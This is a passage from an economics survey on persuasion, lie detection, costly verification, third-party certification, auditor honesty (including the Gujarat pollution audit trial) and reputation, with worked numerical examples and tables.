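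The outcome also depends on when the receiver decides whether to check. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026), the receiver sees the sender's rule and commits to a probability of checking before any message arrives. Suppose again that three projects in ten are good, and that checking with probability p costs 0.2p². If the sender recommends 30 bad projects out of 100 along with the 30 good ones, the receiver checks with probability 0.75 and accepts 37.5 projects on average. If the sender recommends only 20 bad ones, the receiver checks with probability 0.5 and accepts 40, so the sender gains by being more honest. The paper shows that the sender never reveals less than it would if checks were impossible, and reveals more when doing so reduces checking enough. Unlike in the original example, the receiver incurs checking costs, because it has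 to decide on checks before it knows what the sender will say.

### Better detection can mean more lies

A sender who commits to a rule can also adjust it to offset better detection. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, assume that the receiver pays nothing for checks and that each lie is detected with a fixed probability, d. Without detection, the sender in the project example calls 43 percent of bad projects good. If d rises to 0.3, a claim that isn't exposed as a lie is more believable, so the sender can lie more often and still be believed. The sender now calls 61 percent of bad projects good, and as many lies go undetected as before. The receiver still accepts 60 projects in 100 and still gains nothing.

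This continues until d reaches 0.57, when the sender calls every bad project good. Above that value, better detection helps the receiver, but the sender also starts calling some good projects bad. A receiver who catches this lie learns that the project is good and accepts it.

Lie detection has no effect if the sender can use a message that is false whatever the project is like, because flagging that message as a lie gives the receiver no information about the project. Min and Ederer prove that with more than two states or messages, lie detection of any quality does not change either side's payoff.

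### Cheap talk with paid lie detection

A sender that finds a project is bad would still like to recommend it. If nothing holds the sender to its rule, it may recommend every project. At c = 0.1, the receiver would then check every project, accept the 30 good ones and earn 0.2 instead of 0.27. The sender loses too, because acceptances fall from 33 to 30. Yang cites a 2018 cheap-talk paper by Zhao in which the receiver never accepts a project without a successful check, because every sender would lie if it did.

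Cheap talk can do better when there are more than two possible truths. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a sender whose quality is a number from 0 to 1. The sender wants the highest rating whatever the truth, while the receiver wants an accurate rating and loses the square of any error. With interests so opposed, cheap talk without checking conveys nothing. But the receiver can pay c to find out whether the sender's claim is true. A check that exposes a lie doesn't reveal the sender's quality.

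In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly and a check costs about 0.087.

| Quality | Claim | Rating if unchecked | Rating if checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 | At least 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Between 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.375 | Never checked |
| 0 to 0.25 | At least 0.5 (a lie) | 0.54 | 0.125 |

If senders are indifferent to risk, the receiver checks 40 percent of the high claims. A liar's average rating is then 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.375, the same as for the modest claim. A sender of middling quality gains nothing by making the high claim, because if a check exposed the lie, the receiver would assume it came from the bottom quarter. Kartik's model includes a direct penalty for lying in the sender's payoff, which grows with the size of the lie. He finds that almost everyone exaggerates and receivers discount what they hear. In Sadakane and Tam's model,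 the penalty comes from the receiver's suspicion, and only senders of low quality lie.

Whether lying and inspection can coexist depends on the inspection cost and on average quality. If a share w of the senders making a claim are lying, and the honest ones are better by D on average, a check is worth w(1 − w)D². D is at most 1 and w(1 − w) is at most 1/4, so lying and inspection coexist only if c is below 1/4. Average quality also has to be below

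1/2 + √(1/4 − c).

Lying is worthwhile only if an unchecked claim receives an above-average rating. When the average is very high, a claim can receive such a rating only if few liars make it, and then it isn't worth checking. For a claim with an above-average rating to be worth checking, average quality must be below 0.9 at c = 0.09 and below 0.6 at c = 0.24.

When both conditions hold, there is an equilibrium that is better for the receiver than ignoring the sender. It always involves some lying, because a receiver who expected none would never check. Being able to check doesn't guarantee this improvement, because there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender.

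Sadakane and Tam also find the receiver's best equilibrium when quality is spread evenly. Senders of high quality state it exactly, and the receiver checks some of these claims. Senders in a middle range of width 2√c all make the same vague claim, which the receiver never checks because these senders are too similar for a check to be worthwhile. Senders below that range imitate the high-quality ones, but they make up less than a tenth of all senders at any inspection cost. The information from each check is worth exactly what the check costs, so the receiver's whole benefit comes from deterring middling senders. If checks were worth more than they cost, that would mean too many senders were lying.

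### When the sender does not know the inspection cost

In that equilibrium, the receiver treats any unexpected claim as coming from the worst possible sender, so a middling sender makes the vague claim instead of stating its exact quality. *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) assumes instead that the receiver believes unexpected claims and that only the receiver knows its inspection cost. Senders above some threshold then tell the truth, and those below it lie by imitating them. Apart from a borderline case, liars use every claim that honest senders make, and the receiver checks each one with some probability.

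Suppose a lobbyist knows whether a policy's effect will be 0, 1/3 or 1, all equally likely, and the legislator's inspection cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. Shaver's conditions imply that the lobbyist lies only when the effect is 0. In that case, the lobbyist claims an effect of 1 about a third of the time and 1/3 otherwise. The legislator checks 76 percent of claims of 1 and 11 percent of claims of 1/3, so the lobbyist's expected benefit is the same for either lie.

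If the highest possible inspection cost is above 0.75, a lobbyist whose policy has an effect of 1/3 also claims an effect of 1, and the deception rate rises from one third to two thirds. Between about 0.39 and 0.75, both outcomes are possible. Lower inspection costs therefore deter this lobbyist, but the lobbyist with a useless policy keeps lying even as the highest cost approaches zero and the legislator checks almost everything. On catching the lie, the legislator concludes that the policy is useless, just as if the lobbyist had told the truth. The deception rate stays at one third, but almost none of the lies succeed.

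Unlike in Sadakane and Tam's best equilibrium, the receiver also gains from the checks themselves, because a legislator's inspection cost can be lower than the value of the information. Deterrence can even make checks more informative. If the middling lobbyist is honest, a claim of 1 comes from either the best case or the worst, and a check tells them apart. When the highest inspection cost is just below 0.75, information from checks is worth about 0.167 on average if the middling lobbyist is honest and 0.154 if it lies.

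### Checking the message or checking the state

Shaver's legislator can look up the studies a lobbyist cites and see whether they say what the lobbyist claims. This checks the message, whereas finding out whether the policy will work in the legislator's own district would check the state, the underlying fact. Similarly, a call to an employer might show that a borrower who claimed zero income has a job, while a tax transcript would show how much the borrower earns. The difference disappears when only two states are possible, because if a project must be either good or bad, disproving the claim that it is good shows that it is bad.

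Checking a sender's exact quality gives the receiver more information than checking only the message, but Sadakane and Tam show that it can leave the receiver worse off at the same cost. If every check reveals exact quality, a middling sender loses nothing by exaggerating, because it gets the rating it deserves if checked and may get a better one if not. Every sender therefore exaggerates, and the claims convey nothing. The receiver checks everyone if the cost of a check, c, is below the variance of quality (1/12 when quality is spread evenly), and otherwise checks nobody. A receiver who can check only the message doesn't know how bad an exposed liar is, and that uncertainty keeps middling senders honest.

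| Inspection cost (c) | Receiver's average loss when checking messages (best equilibrium) | Receiver's average loss when checking the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.04 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.09 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The advantage of message checks is largest at intermediate costs. Sadakane and Tam therefore argue that fact-checkers should publish verdicts on politicians' statements instead of teaching the public about the issues behind them. But the comparison assumes that the receiver can't punish senders. With a fine for exaggeration, a check that revealed the exact truth could deter middling senders too. The comparison also uses the receiver's best equilibrium for message checks, which people may not reach.

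A receiver may also be able to check only part of the state. *Essays in Microeconomic Theory* (Gao, 2019) includes a chapter, written with Ian Ball, about a buyer who has time to inspect only some of a product's features. Suppose a product has two features, each independently good with probability 0.4. A good feature is worth 1, the price is 0.9, and the buyer can inspect one feature for free. A buyer who inspects a feature at random and buys only if it is good will buy 40 percent of the time and gain 0.20 on average.

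If the seller can now say which feature to inspect, it names a good one if there is one, since that is the only way to make a sale. The buyer then buys 64 percent of the time and gains 0.22. The seller's word alone would be uninformative, because it wants a sale whatever the product is like, but its word becomes useful when it tells the buyer where to look. Gao finds that at some prices the seller would do no better even if it could commit to a rule in advance.

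## Certification: when the sender pays for the check

A seller who names the feature to inspect still depends on the buyer to look at it. Many sellers instead pay a third party for a check and show buyers the result.

### Silence as bad news

Suppose each seller knows the quality of its good, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If nobody can prove anything, every good sells for the average, 0.5. If proof is free, every seller above 0.5 provides it to get a better price. The remaining goods are worth 0.25 on average and now sell for that, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 prove their quality too. The price of an unproven good falls to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and so on until every seller except the worst gains from proving its quality.

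Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, describes buyers who expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavorable to his product. Grossman reached the same conclusion that year in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

The argument assumes that sellers can't lie, that proof costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, if some sellers have no information, a seller with bad news can pass as one of them. If half of all sellers don't know the quality of their goods, for example, an unproven good sells for 0.41, and every informed seller whose good is worth less than that keeps quiet. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers another exception, in which the sender is unsure what the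 audience would like to hear.

### What a fee does

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a paper by Robert Verrecchia (1983) study sellers for whom disclosure is costly. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out the case in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a certifier charges a fee, k.

A seller of quality q who buys a certificate sells for q and keeps q − k. If every seller below some cutoff t stays silent, uncertified goods are worth t/2 on average and sell for that price. A seller exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two, so

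t − k = t/2, or t = 2k.

Sellers above 2k buy a certificate and the rest stay silent.

| Certification fee (k) | Sellers who stay silent | What buyers expect an uncertified good to be worth | Fees paid, averaged over all sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

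If a certificate costs k = 0.5, even the best seller would keep only 0.5 after paying for it, the same as it would get without one.

A higher fee leads more sellers to skip certification, but it doesn't let any of them deceive buyers. Doubling the fee from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the share of uncertified sellers from 20 to 40 percent, and every certificate is still true. Uncertified sellers may call their goods excellent, but buyers ignore the claim because any uncertified seller could make it. In the one-shot inspection game, by contrast, doubling the cost of a check doubled the deception rate.

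Buyers are also right on average about uncertified goods, but they know less about each one. At a fee of 0.1, an uncertified good could be worth anything from 0 to 0.2 and sells for 0.1. The higher the fee, the better buyers think of sellers who haven't paid it, because the fee could explain why a good seller didn't certify.

In this example the fees only change who gets how much. Goods sell for 0.5 on average whatever the fee, so at k = 0.1 sellers are on average 0.08 worse off than if certificates didn't exist. A seller of quality 0.5 pays for a certificate and keeps 0.4. It would have received 0.5 in a market without certificates, but now that better sellers have them, it would get only 0.1 without one.

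Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, and that the government should subsidize sales made without disclosure. At k = 0.1, a subsidy of 0.4 for each uncertified sale would end certification. He warned that the result seems to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent quality.

Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse, which leaves welfare quite low. If the price of an uncertified good falls below the cost of making it, some goods worth making disappear along with the bad ones. Certification can also keep the best sellers in the market, since they may leave without it.

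### Whether the seller or the buyer should pay

The economist George Akerlof described that second problem in 1970. Buyers who can't recognize quality will pay only what a good of average quality is worth to them, so sellers whose goods cost more than that to make drop out. In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) ask whether it matters if the buyer or the seller pays a certifier to solve this problem. In their model, the certifier never lies and sets its own fee.

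Suppose a good product is worth 5 to the buyer and costs 3 to make, while a bad one is worth 1 and costs nothing to make. Four sellers in ten have the good product. Without certification, buyers will pay at most the average value of 2.6. That is less than a good product costs to make, so the good sellers leave and only bad products reach the market.

If the seller pays, the certifier charges 2, the most a good seller can afford. Good sellers buy a certificate and sell for 5. Bad sellers gain nothing from a certificate, so they go without and sell for 1. The buyer knows the quality of every product, including those without a certificate.

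If the buyer pays, the seller first names a price, and the buyer then decides whether to have the product checked. A bad seller can now ask for the same price as a good one. This is an inspection game like the earlier ones, and both sides randomize. The certifier charges 1 and good sellers ask for 3. The buyer checks two thirds of the products offered at 3, so a bad seller who asks for 3 earns 1 on average, the same as an honest price would bring. Two thirds of bad sellers ask for 3, so half of the products at that price are bad, and a check saves the buyer 1 on average, which equals its cost.

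The table assumes that each inspection costs the certifier 0.2. Its last column shows a certifier that charges buyers almost nothing.

| | Seller pays | Buyer pays | Buyer pays almost nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | 2 | 1 | Near 0 |
| Bad sellers who ask for a high price | 0% | 67% | Near 0% |
| Chance of an inspection | 40% | 53% | 32% |
| Chance of a sale | 100% | 73% | Near 100% |
| Certifier's average profit | 0.72 | 0.43 | −0.06 |
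| Total gain for seller, buyer and certifier | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.34 |

When the seller pays for certification, it signals quality, and the lack of a certificate is as informative as its presence. Buyer-paid certification only deters false claims, and nobody learns anything from a buyer's decision to skip the check. It is still better than no certification, which would produce a total gain of 0.6.

When the buyer pays, most of the loss comes from the fee. Buyers will pay the most for a check when they are most uncertain, so a certifier that sells to buyers profits from their uncertainty. At a fee of 1, a buyer who sees a high price thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. If the fee only covered the inspection cost of 0.2, only 4 percent of bad sellers would ask for a high price, and the total gain would be almost as large as when the seller pays.

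Below a fee of about 0.16 the ranking reverses, because buyers can deter bad sellers without checking every good product, which saves on inspections. Stahl and Strausz use this result to explain consumer organizations such as Consumer Reports in the United States and Stiftung Warentest in Germany, which sell their findings to consumers. Donations and public subsidies may let these organizations charge less than their testing costs.

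Commercial certifiers usually sell their services to the seller rather than the buyer, which is also more profitable in the model. In the car industry, the supplier of a part, not the manufacturer buying it, requests the test in about 80 percent of cases. Selling to the seller is still more profitable if good sellers can cut corners, but the certifier earns less. In the example, a good seller could earn 1 by making the bad product, so the certifier would have to lower its fee from 2 to 1.

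Credit-rating agencies mostly charged investors until the 1970s and now mostly charge the companies whose bonds they rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics wanted investors to pay again because they suspected agencies of favoring their clients. In *Who Should Pay for Certification?*, Stahl and Strausz (2011) reply that switching back makes sense only if such favoritism is significantly worse when the issuer pays. Their recommendation that sellers initiate certification likewise holds only as long as certification is truthful.

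### Certificates that reveal very little

Even a truthful certifier may choose to reveal almost nothing. If sellers' quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and inspections cost the certifier nothing, a certifier that reveals exact quality and charges everyone the same fee earns the most by charging 0.25. Half of the sellers pay, so it earns 0.125 per seller, averaged over all sellers.

Now suppose the certifier approves every product that isn't worthless, and buyers assume that any product without its approval is worthless. An approved product sells for 0.5, the average value of all products, and an unapproved one sells for nothing. Every seller will therefore pay up to 0.5 for approval, and the certifier earns four times as much as before. Buyers learn nothing from seeing a certificate, since every seller has one. Sellers pay for it only because of what buyers would assume if they didn't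 have it.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets where the sender pays for certification, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the surplus. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

Stahl and Strausz point out that Lizzeri's certifier only redistributes money, because the market in his model is already efficient without certification. The certifier also has to charge the same fee for every certificate. If it could charge each seller a fee equal to its certified quality, it would earn the same 0.5 on average while revealing everything. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* lets producers choose their quality, and a monopoly certifier then provides noisy signals. If certificates revealed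 nothing, producers would have no reason to make anything good, and the certifier would have less to take a share of.

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find another way for a certifier to profit from vagueness. The certifier leaves some sellers uninformed about their own goods, so sellers with bad news can pass as uninformed. A regulator who wanted the market to learn as much as possible would prefer a less precise test than the certifier does.

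Some real certificates are deliberately coarse. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratory gives products a pass or fail label and typically keeps the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's exact consumption. This fits the theory, but simple labels may just be easier for shoppers to use.

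### What keeps a certifier honest

A certifier can also sell false certificates, or save money by not inspecting. In January 2002, the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease. Strausz asks when the prospect of future fees is enough to keep a certifier honest.

In his model, a new seller arrives each period. Before inspecting the product, the certifier may offer to certify it as perfect in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied to them.

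Without a bribe, a seller with quality below 2k would go uncertified and sell for k. A false certificate would let it sell for 1, so it will pay a bribe of up to 1 − k. The certifier may value the bribe at only a fraction s of what the seller pays, because bribes often take indirect forms. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, allegedly received lucrative extra work in return for approving Enron's accounts.

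An honest certifier sells to a share 1 − 2k of sellers. If each inspection costs it m, its average profit is (1 − 2k)(k − m) per period. A certifier that takes a bribe loses this profit in every later period, so it stays honest if

s(1 − k) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2k)(k − m).

The left side is the bribe and the right side is the present value of all future profits. The condition sets both a minimum and a maximum fee. The certifier has little to lose if the fee is too low, or if it is so close to 0.5 that hardly anyone buys certificates. The table assumes that inspections cost nothing and that bribes keep their full value (m = 0 and s = 1).

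| Discount factor (δ) | Fees that keep a single certifier honest | Fees that keep two certifiers honest if they share the business equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | None | None |
| 0.9 | 0.13 to 0.42 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.06 to 0.47 | 0.12 to 0.43 |

At δ = 0.8, buyers don't trust a certifier at any fee, so it sells nothing. At δ = 0.95, a single certifier can be honest at half the fee that each of two certifiers would need, because it gets all the future business.

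Price competition leads to a monopoly in this model. Certifiers undercut each other until the fee reaches 0.06. No certifier gains by charging less, because buyers would expect it to take bribes. At 0.06, a certifier is honest only if it has the whole market.

Strausz also shows that honesty may require a higher fee than a monopolist would otherwise choose. In the example, a monopolist earns the most at a fee of 0.25, but the condition for honesty is easiest to meet at about 0.29, because a higher fee raises the price of uncertified goods and so lowers the bribe that sellers will pay. The higher fee is needed only when δ is between about 0.854 and 0.857, so this result matters little in the example and is less important than the floor on the fee.

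The same reasoning explains why producers hire certifiers instead of building their own reputations for honesty. Suppose ten producers take turns selling, and any that cheats its customers loses their trust. Because each producer sells only once every ten periods, it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.96. A certifier that serves all ten stays honest if δ is at least 0.854, because it can take only one bribe at a time but would lose the income from all ten if it were caught.

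After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required American accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. This makes it harder for a client to disguise a bribe as consulting work, which lowers s. But Strausz warns that the separation may make capture more likely, because it also reduces the future income an auditor would risk by taking a bribe.

Future income can also weaken a certifier's standards. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, show that a certifier's profit rises and then falls as its reputation for accuracy grows. Accuracy attracts good sellers but may drive away bad ones, who are also paying customers. A certifier already known to be accurate may therefore provide worse information to keep the bad sellers.

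### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Strausz's certifier has a reason to be honest because it loses business when buyers stop believing it. Auditors of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat had no such reason. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and plants had to buy the reports even though the board thought them too inaccurate to use.

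Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, about half of which they randomly assigned to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
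- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, or about $900.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Textile plants were the most common kind in the sample, and a proper audit of one cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Late in the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of these plants without telling the auditors in advance.

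Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56 percent were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new ones. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more honestly, rather than from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. In the terms of the earlier models, many of these auditors were strategic senders.

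The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

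Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the board rarely used its harshest penalties on anyone else, so plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in less than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

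The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, but weaker evidence about who should choose and pay them, because all the plants under the new rules got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts would do little separately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep attracting business despite the repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but the researchers did not assign it at random.

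Stahl and Strausz argue for letting sellers pay only when certification is voluntary, so the results don't contradict their case. A seller who chooses to be certified gains nothing from a certificate that buyers don't believe, whereas a Gujarati plant needed only a document that satisfied the law. Even a certifier that depends on investors' trust may favor its clients, though. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

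In each year of the Gujarat trial, about 30 percent of plants filed no audit, even though the law allowed the board to shut them down for it. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but there are signs that under the old rules, the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones. Those plants would have gained nothing by not filing if the board had assumed the worst about any plant that didn't file, as Milgrom's buyers would.

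Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. The trial lasted only two years, and they caution that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

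## How the sender's reputation changes lying and inspection

A receiver who thinks most senders are honest has less reason to pay for checks, which makes lying safer for dishonest senders. A good reputation can accompany either more or less lying, depending largely on how good it is and whether the two sides will deal again.

### A share of honest senders in a single encounter

In the one-shot inspection game with its usual numbers (g = 1, f = 4, r = ℓ = 1, c = 0.3 and perfect checks), suppose a share λ of senders never lie. The receiver can't tell who they are, so every sender has reputation λ. A check is still worth its cost only if at least 15 percent of claims are false. The other senders are strategic and tell all the lies, so each of them lies with probability 0.15/(1 − λ).

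| Reputation (λ) | Strategic senders who lie | Deception rate (a) | Inspection rate (p) | Undetected lies, as a share of all claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.86 | 100% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Until λ reaches 0.85, adding honest senders changes only how often the others lie, as adding habitually honest taxpayers did in the tax game. This is because each side still randomizes with probabilities set by the other side's payoffs, and the share of honest senders is not part of anyone's payoff. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this dependence on the other side's payoffs as a key finding about these games.

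The trust threshold in this game is 1 − c/[d(r + ℓ)] = 0.85. When the share of honest senders is above this threshold, the receiver stops inspecting, because lies are too rare to be worth looking for even if every strategic sender lies. Undetected lies then jump from 12 percent of claims to nearly 15 percent, and they don't fall below 12 percent again until honest senders make up more than 88 percent of the population.

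If c falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.95. In a population with λ = 0.9, the receiver now checks 20 percent of claims instead of none, and the deception rate falls from 10 to 5 percent.

A strategic sender earns nothing on average below the reputation threshold and 1 per claim above it, so it benefits from a higher reputation. If both sides kept playing the one-shot equilibrium without looking ahead, each clean check would divide the sender's reputation by 0.85. Four clean checks would raise it from 0.5 to 0.96, after which the sender could lie forever. A sender who looked ahead would want to pass those four checks, so it would lie less often than in the one-shot equilibrium.

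### When a lie puts future business at risk

Suppose that honest dealing pays the sender w in every period. A lie brings an extra g, which the sender keeps even if caught, but detection ends the relationship. There is no fine. The future business is worth δw/(1 − δ) today, and a sender who lies loses it with probability p if checks are perfect. Honesty therefore pays when

p ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δw).

With g = 1 and w = 0.5, the receiver has to check 22 percent of claims if δ = 0.9 and 11 percent if δ = 0.95. If δ is below 2/3, the sender lies even when the claim is certain to be checked.

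At δ = 0.9, the sender's future business is worth 4.5. Losing it deters lying about as well as the fine of 4 did in the one-shot game, which required an inspection rate of 20 percent. If a sender who was caught also had to give back the gain from lying, an inspection rate of 18 percent would be enough.

This kind of deterrence depends on others being able to recognize a sender who has been caught lying. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which models networked agents that advertise their capabilities, finds that patience and a reasonable chance of detection can be enough to make false credentials unprofitable. But the agents need persistent identities, because one that can return under a new name loses nothing by being caught.

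The condition also takes the inspection rate for granted, though a receiver that can't commit may not keep it up.

### Reputation when the end is in sight

A known last period causes a separate problem, which the economist Reinhard Selten described using the example of a chain store. A monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. Whenever one enters, the monopolist can give in or start a price war that hurts them both. The only reason to fight is to scare off later competitors. In the last market there are none left to scare, so the monopolist gives in. The next-to-last competitor can work this out, so it knows that the monopolist would gain nothing by fighting it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so all the competitors enter.

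Honesty unravels in the same way. A strategic sender will lie in the last interaction, so the receiver won't rely on what the sender says then. The sender therefore has no future trust to protect in the interaction before that, so it lies there too.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a small doubt about the monopolist is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose competitors think there is one chance in ten that it enjoys price wars, and each would gain 0.5 by entering unopposed and lose 0.5 in a fight. They then stay out until only three are left, or nine if the chance is one in 1,000. An ordinary monopolist would fight any earlier entrant at a loss, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy price wars, and all the remaining competitors would enter. A theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) shows that the length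 of this final stretch doesn't depend on how many markets there are.

The monopolist has to care enough about the future for this to work. If a price war costs it 1 and an undisturbed market earns it 2, it gives in to the first entrant whenever its discount factor is below 1/3.

The same reasoning applies to lying. Suppose a sender deals with 20 receivers in turn, each of whom believes there is a 10 percent chance that the sender is committed to honesty. A receiver who relies on a claim gains 1 if it is true and loses 1 if it is false. The sender earns 1 when a receiver relies on a true claim, 2 when a receiver relies on a lie, and nothing otherwise. Every lie becomes known afterwards, and the sender doesn't discount future earnings.

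| Dealings left, counting this one | Receiver relies on the claim | Strategic sender lies | Reputation after an honest dealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | Always | Never | 0.10 |
| 4 | Always | 22% of the time | 0.125 |
| 3 | Half the time | 57% | 0.25 |
| 2 | Half the time | 67% | 0.50 |
| 1 | Half the time | Always | 1 |

The table follows a sender that has been honest so far and has not yet met a refusal. A strategic sender is honest for the first 16 dealings, and with 1,000 receivers it would be honest for the first 996. Committed and strategic senders behave identically during this time, so a long honest record is no evidence that a sender is committed, and its reputation stays at 0.10. Reputation rises only near the end, when some strategic senders have begun to lie and those still honest are more likely to be committed.

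A strategic sender must randomize between lying and honesty in the last few dealings. If strategic senders were certain to lie with three dealings left, a single honest dealing would prove that a sender was committed to honesty and win complete trust for the other two, so lying wouldn't be worth it. If they were certain to be honest, the receiver would learn nothing about which kind of sender they faced, and the next receiver would have no reason to rely on the sender.

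*Le Bureau des Légendes* applies this kind of unravelling to double agents working for two rival intelligence services. Their position always collapses eventually, partly because both services can foresee what will happen in the final period.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Only conduct can show that the person is reliable, so the person benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel uses this to explain long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The value of the information matters because both a friend and an enemy would tell a truth if they lost nothing by telling it, so by Bayes' rule it would be no evidence of either.

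Sobel also describes when a sender gains by exploiting its reputation. In the repeated-dealing condition, for example, if δ = 0.9, w = 0.5 and detection is certain, the sender's future is worth 4.5. It will tell the truth whenever a lie would gain it less than that, but lie when it could gain 5. A record of honesty on small matters is therefore weak evidence of honesty on large ones. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the sender in these models typically builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. They find something similar in espionage, where a spy holds back secret information for a while so that the target thinks it is safe to act openly.

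### When concern for reputation fails to produce honesty

A sender who wants a good reputation will sometimes lie to look honest. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects that some advisers are biased towards one option. An unbiased adviser who thinks that option is better may recommend the other one to avoid looking biased. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. This can happen even if the adviser wants a good reputation only so that later, honest advice will be believed.

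Honest senders can also fail to build a reputation for honesty. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm that announces the quality it will deliver. An honest firm makes whichever promise benefits it most, but always keeps it. If customers believe that only a dishonest firm would promise high quality, honest firms promise low quality and deliver it. Nobody buys, and customers never see evidence that would correct their belief.

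This outcome disappears for a patient firm if customers know that it occasionally has no choice about quality. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, for example, or a regulator's visit may rule out bad work. Honest firms then sometimes make each possible promise, so a promise of high quality can't be strong evidence that a firm is dishonest. Later customers learn something each time a firm keeps a promise that its customers doubted, and the firm faces only a limited number of periods with such doubts.

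Most of these models require at least a small chance that the sender can't be tempted. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops this assumption. All sellers in the model would like to cut quality after a sale, and they differ only in how much they would save. Suppose a sale brings the seller 1, and a customer gains as much from good quality as they lose from bad. If customers know that good quality costs the seller 0.6, a patient seller can earn at most 0.4 per period. If they think the cost might be only 0.2, Pei's results imply that the same seller can earn up to about 0.62 by alternating between good and bad quality, damaging its reputation and then rebuilding it.

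A seller can rebuild its reputation here because any type of seller might sometimes cheat. In models with a committed honest type, including the next one, a single exposed lie permanently destroys the seller's reputation.

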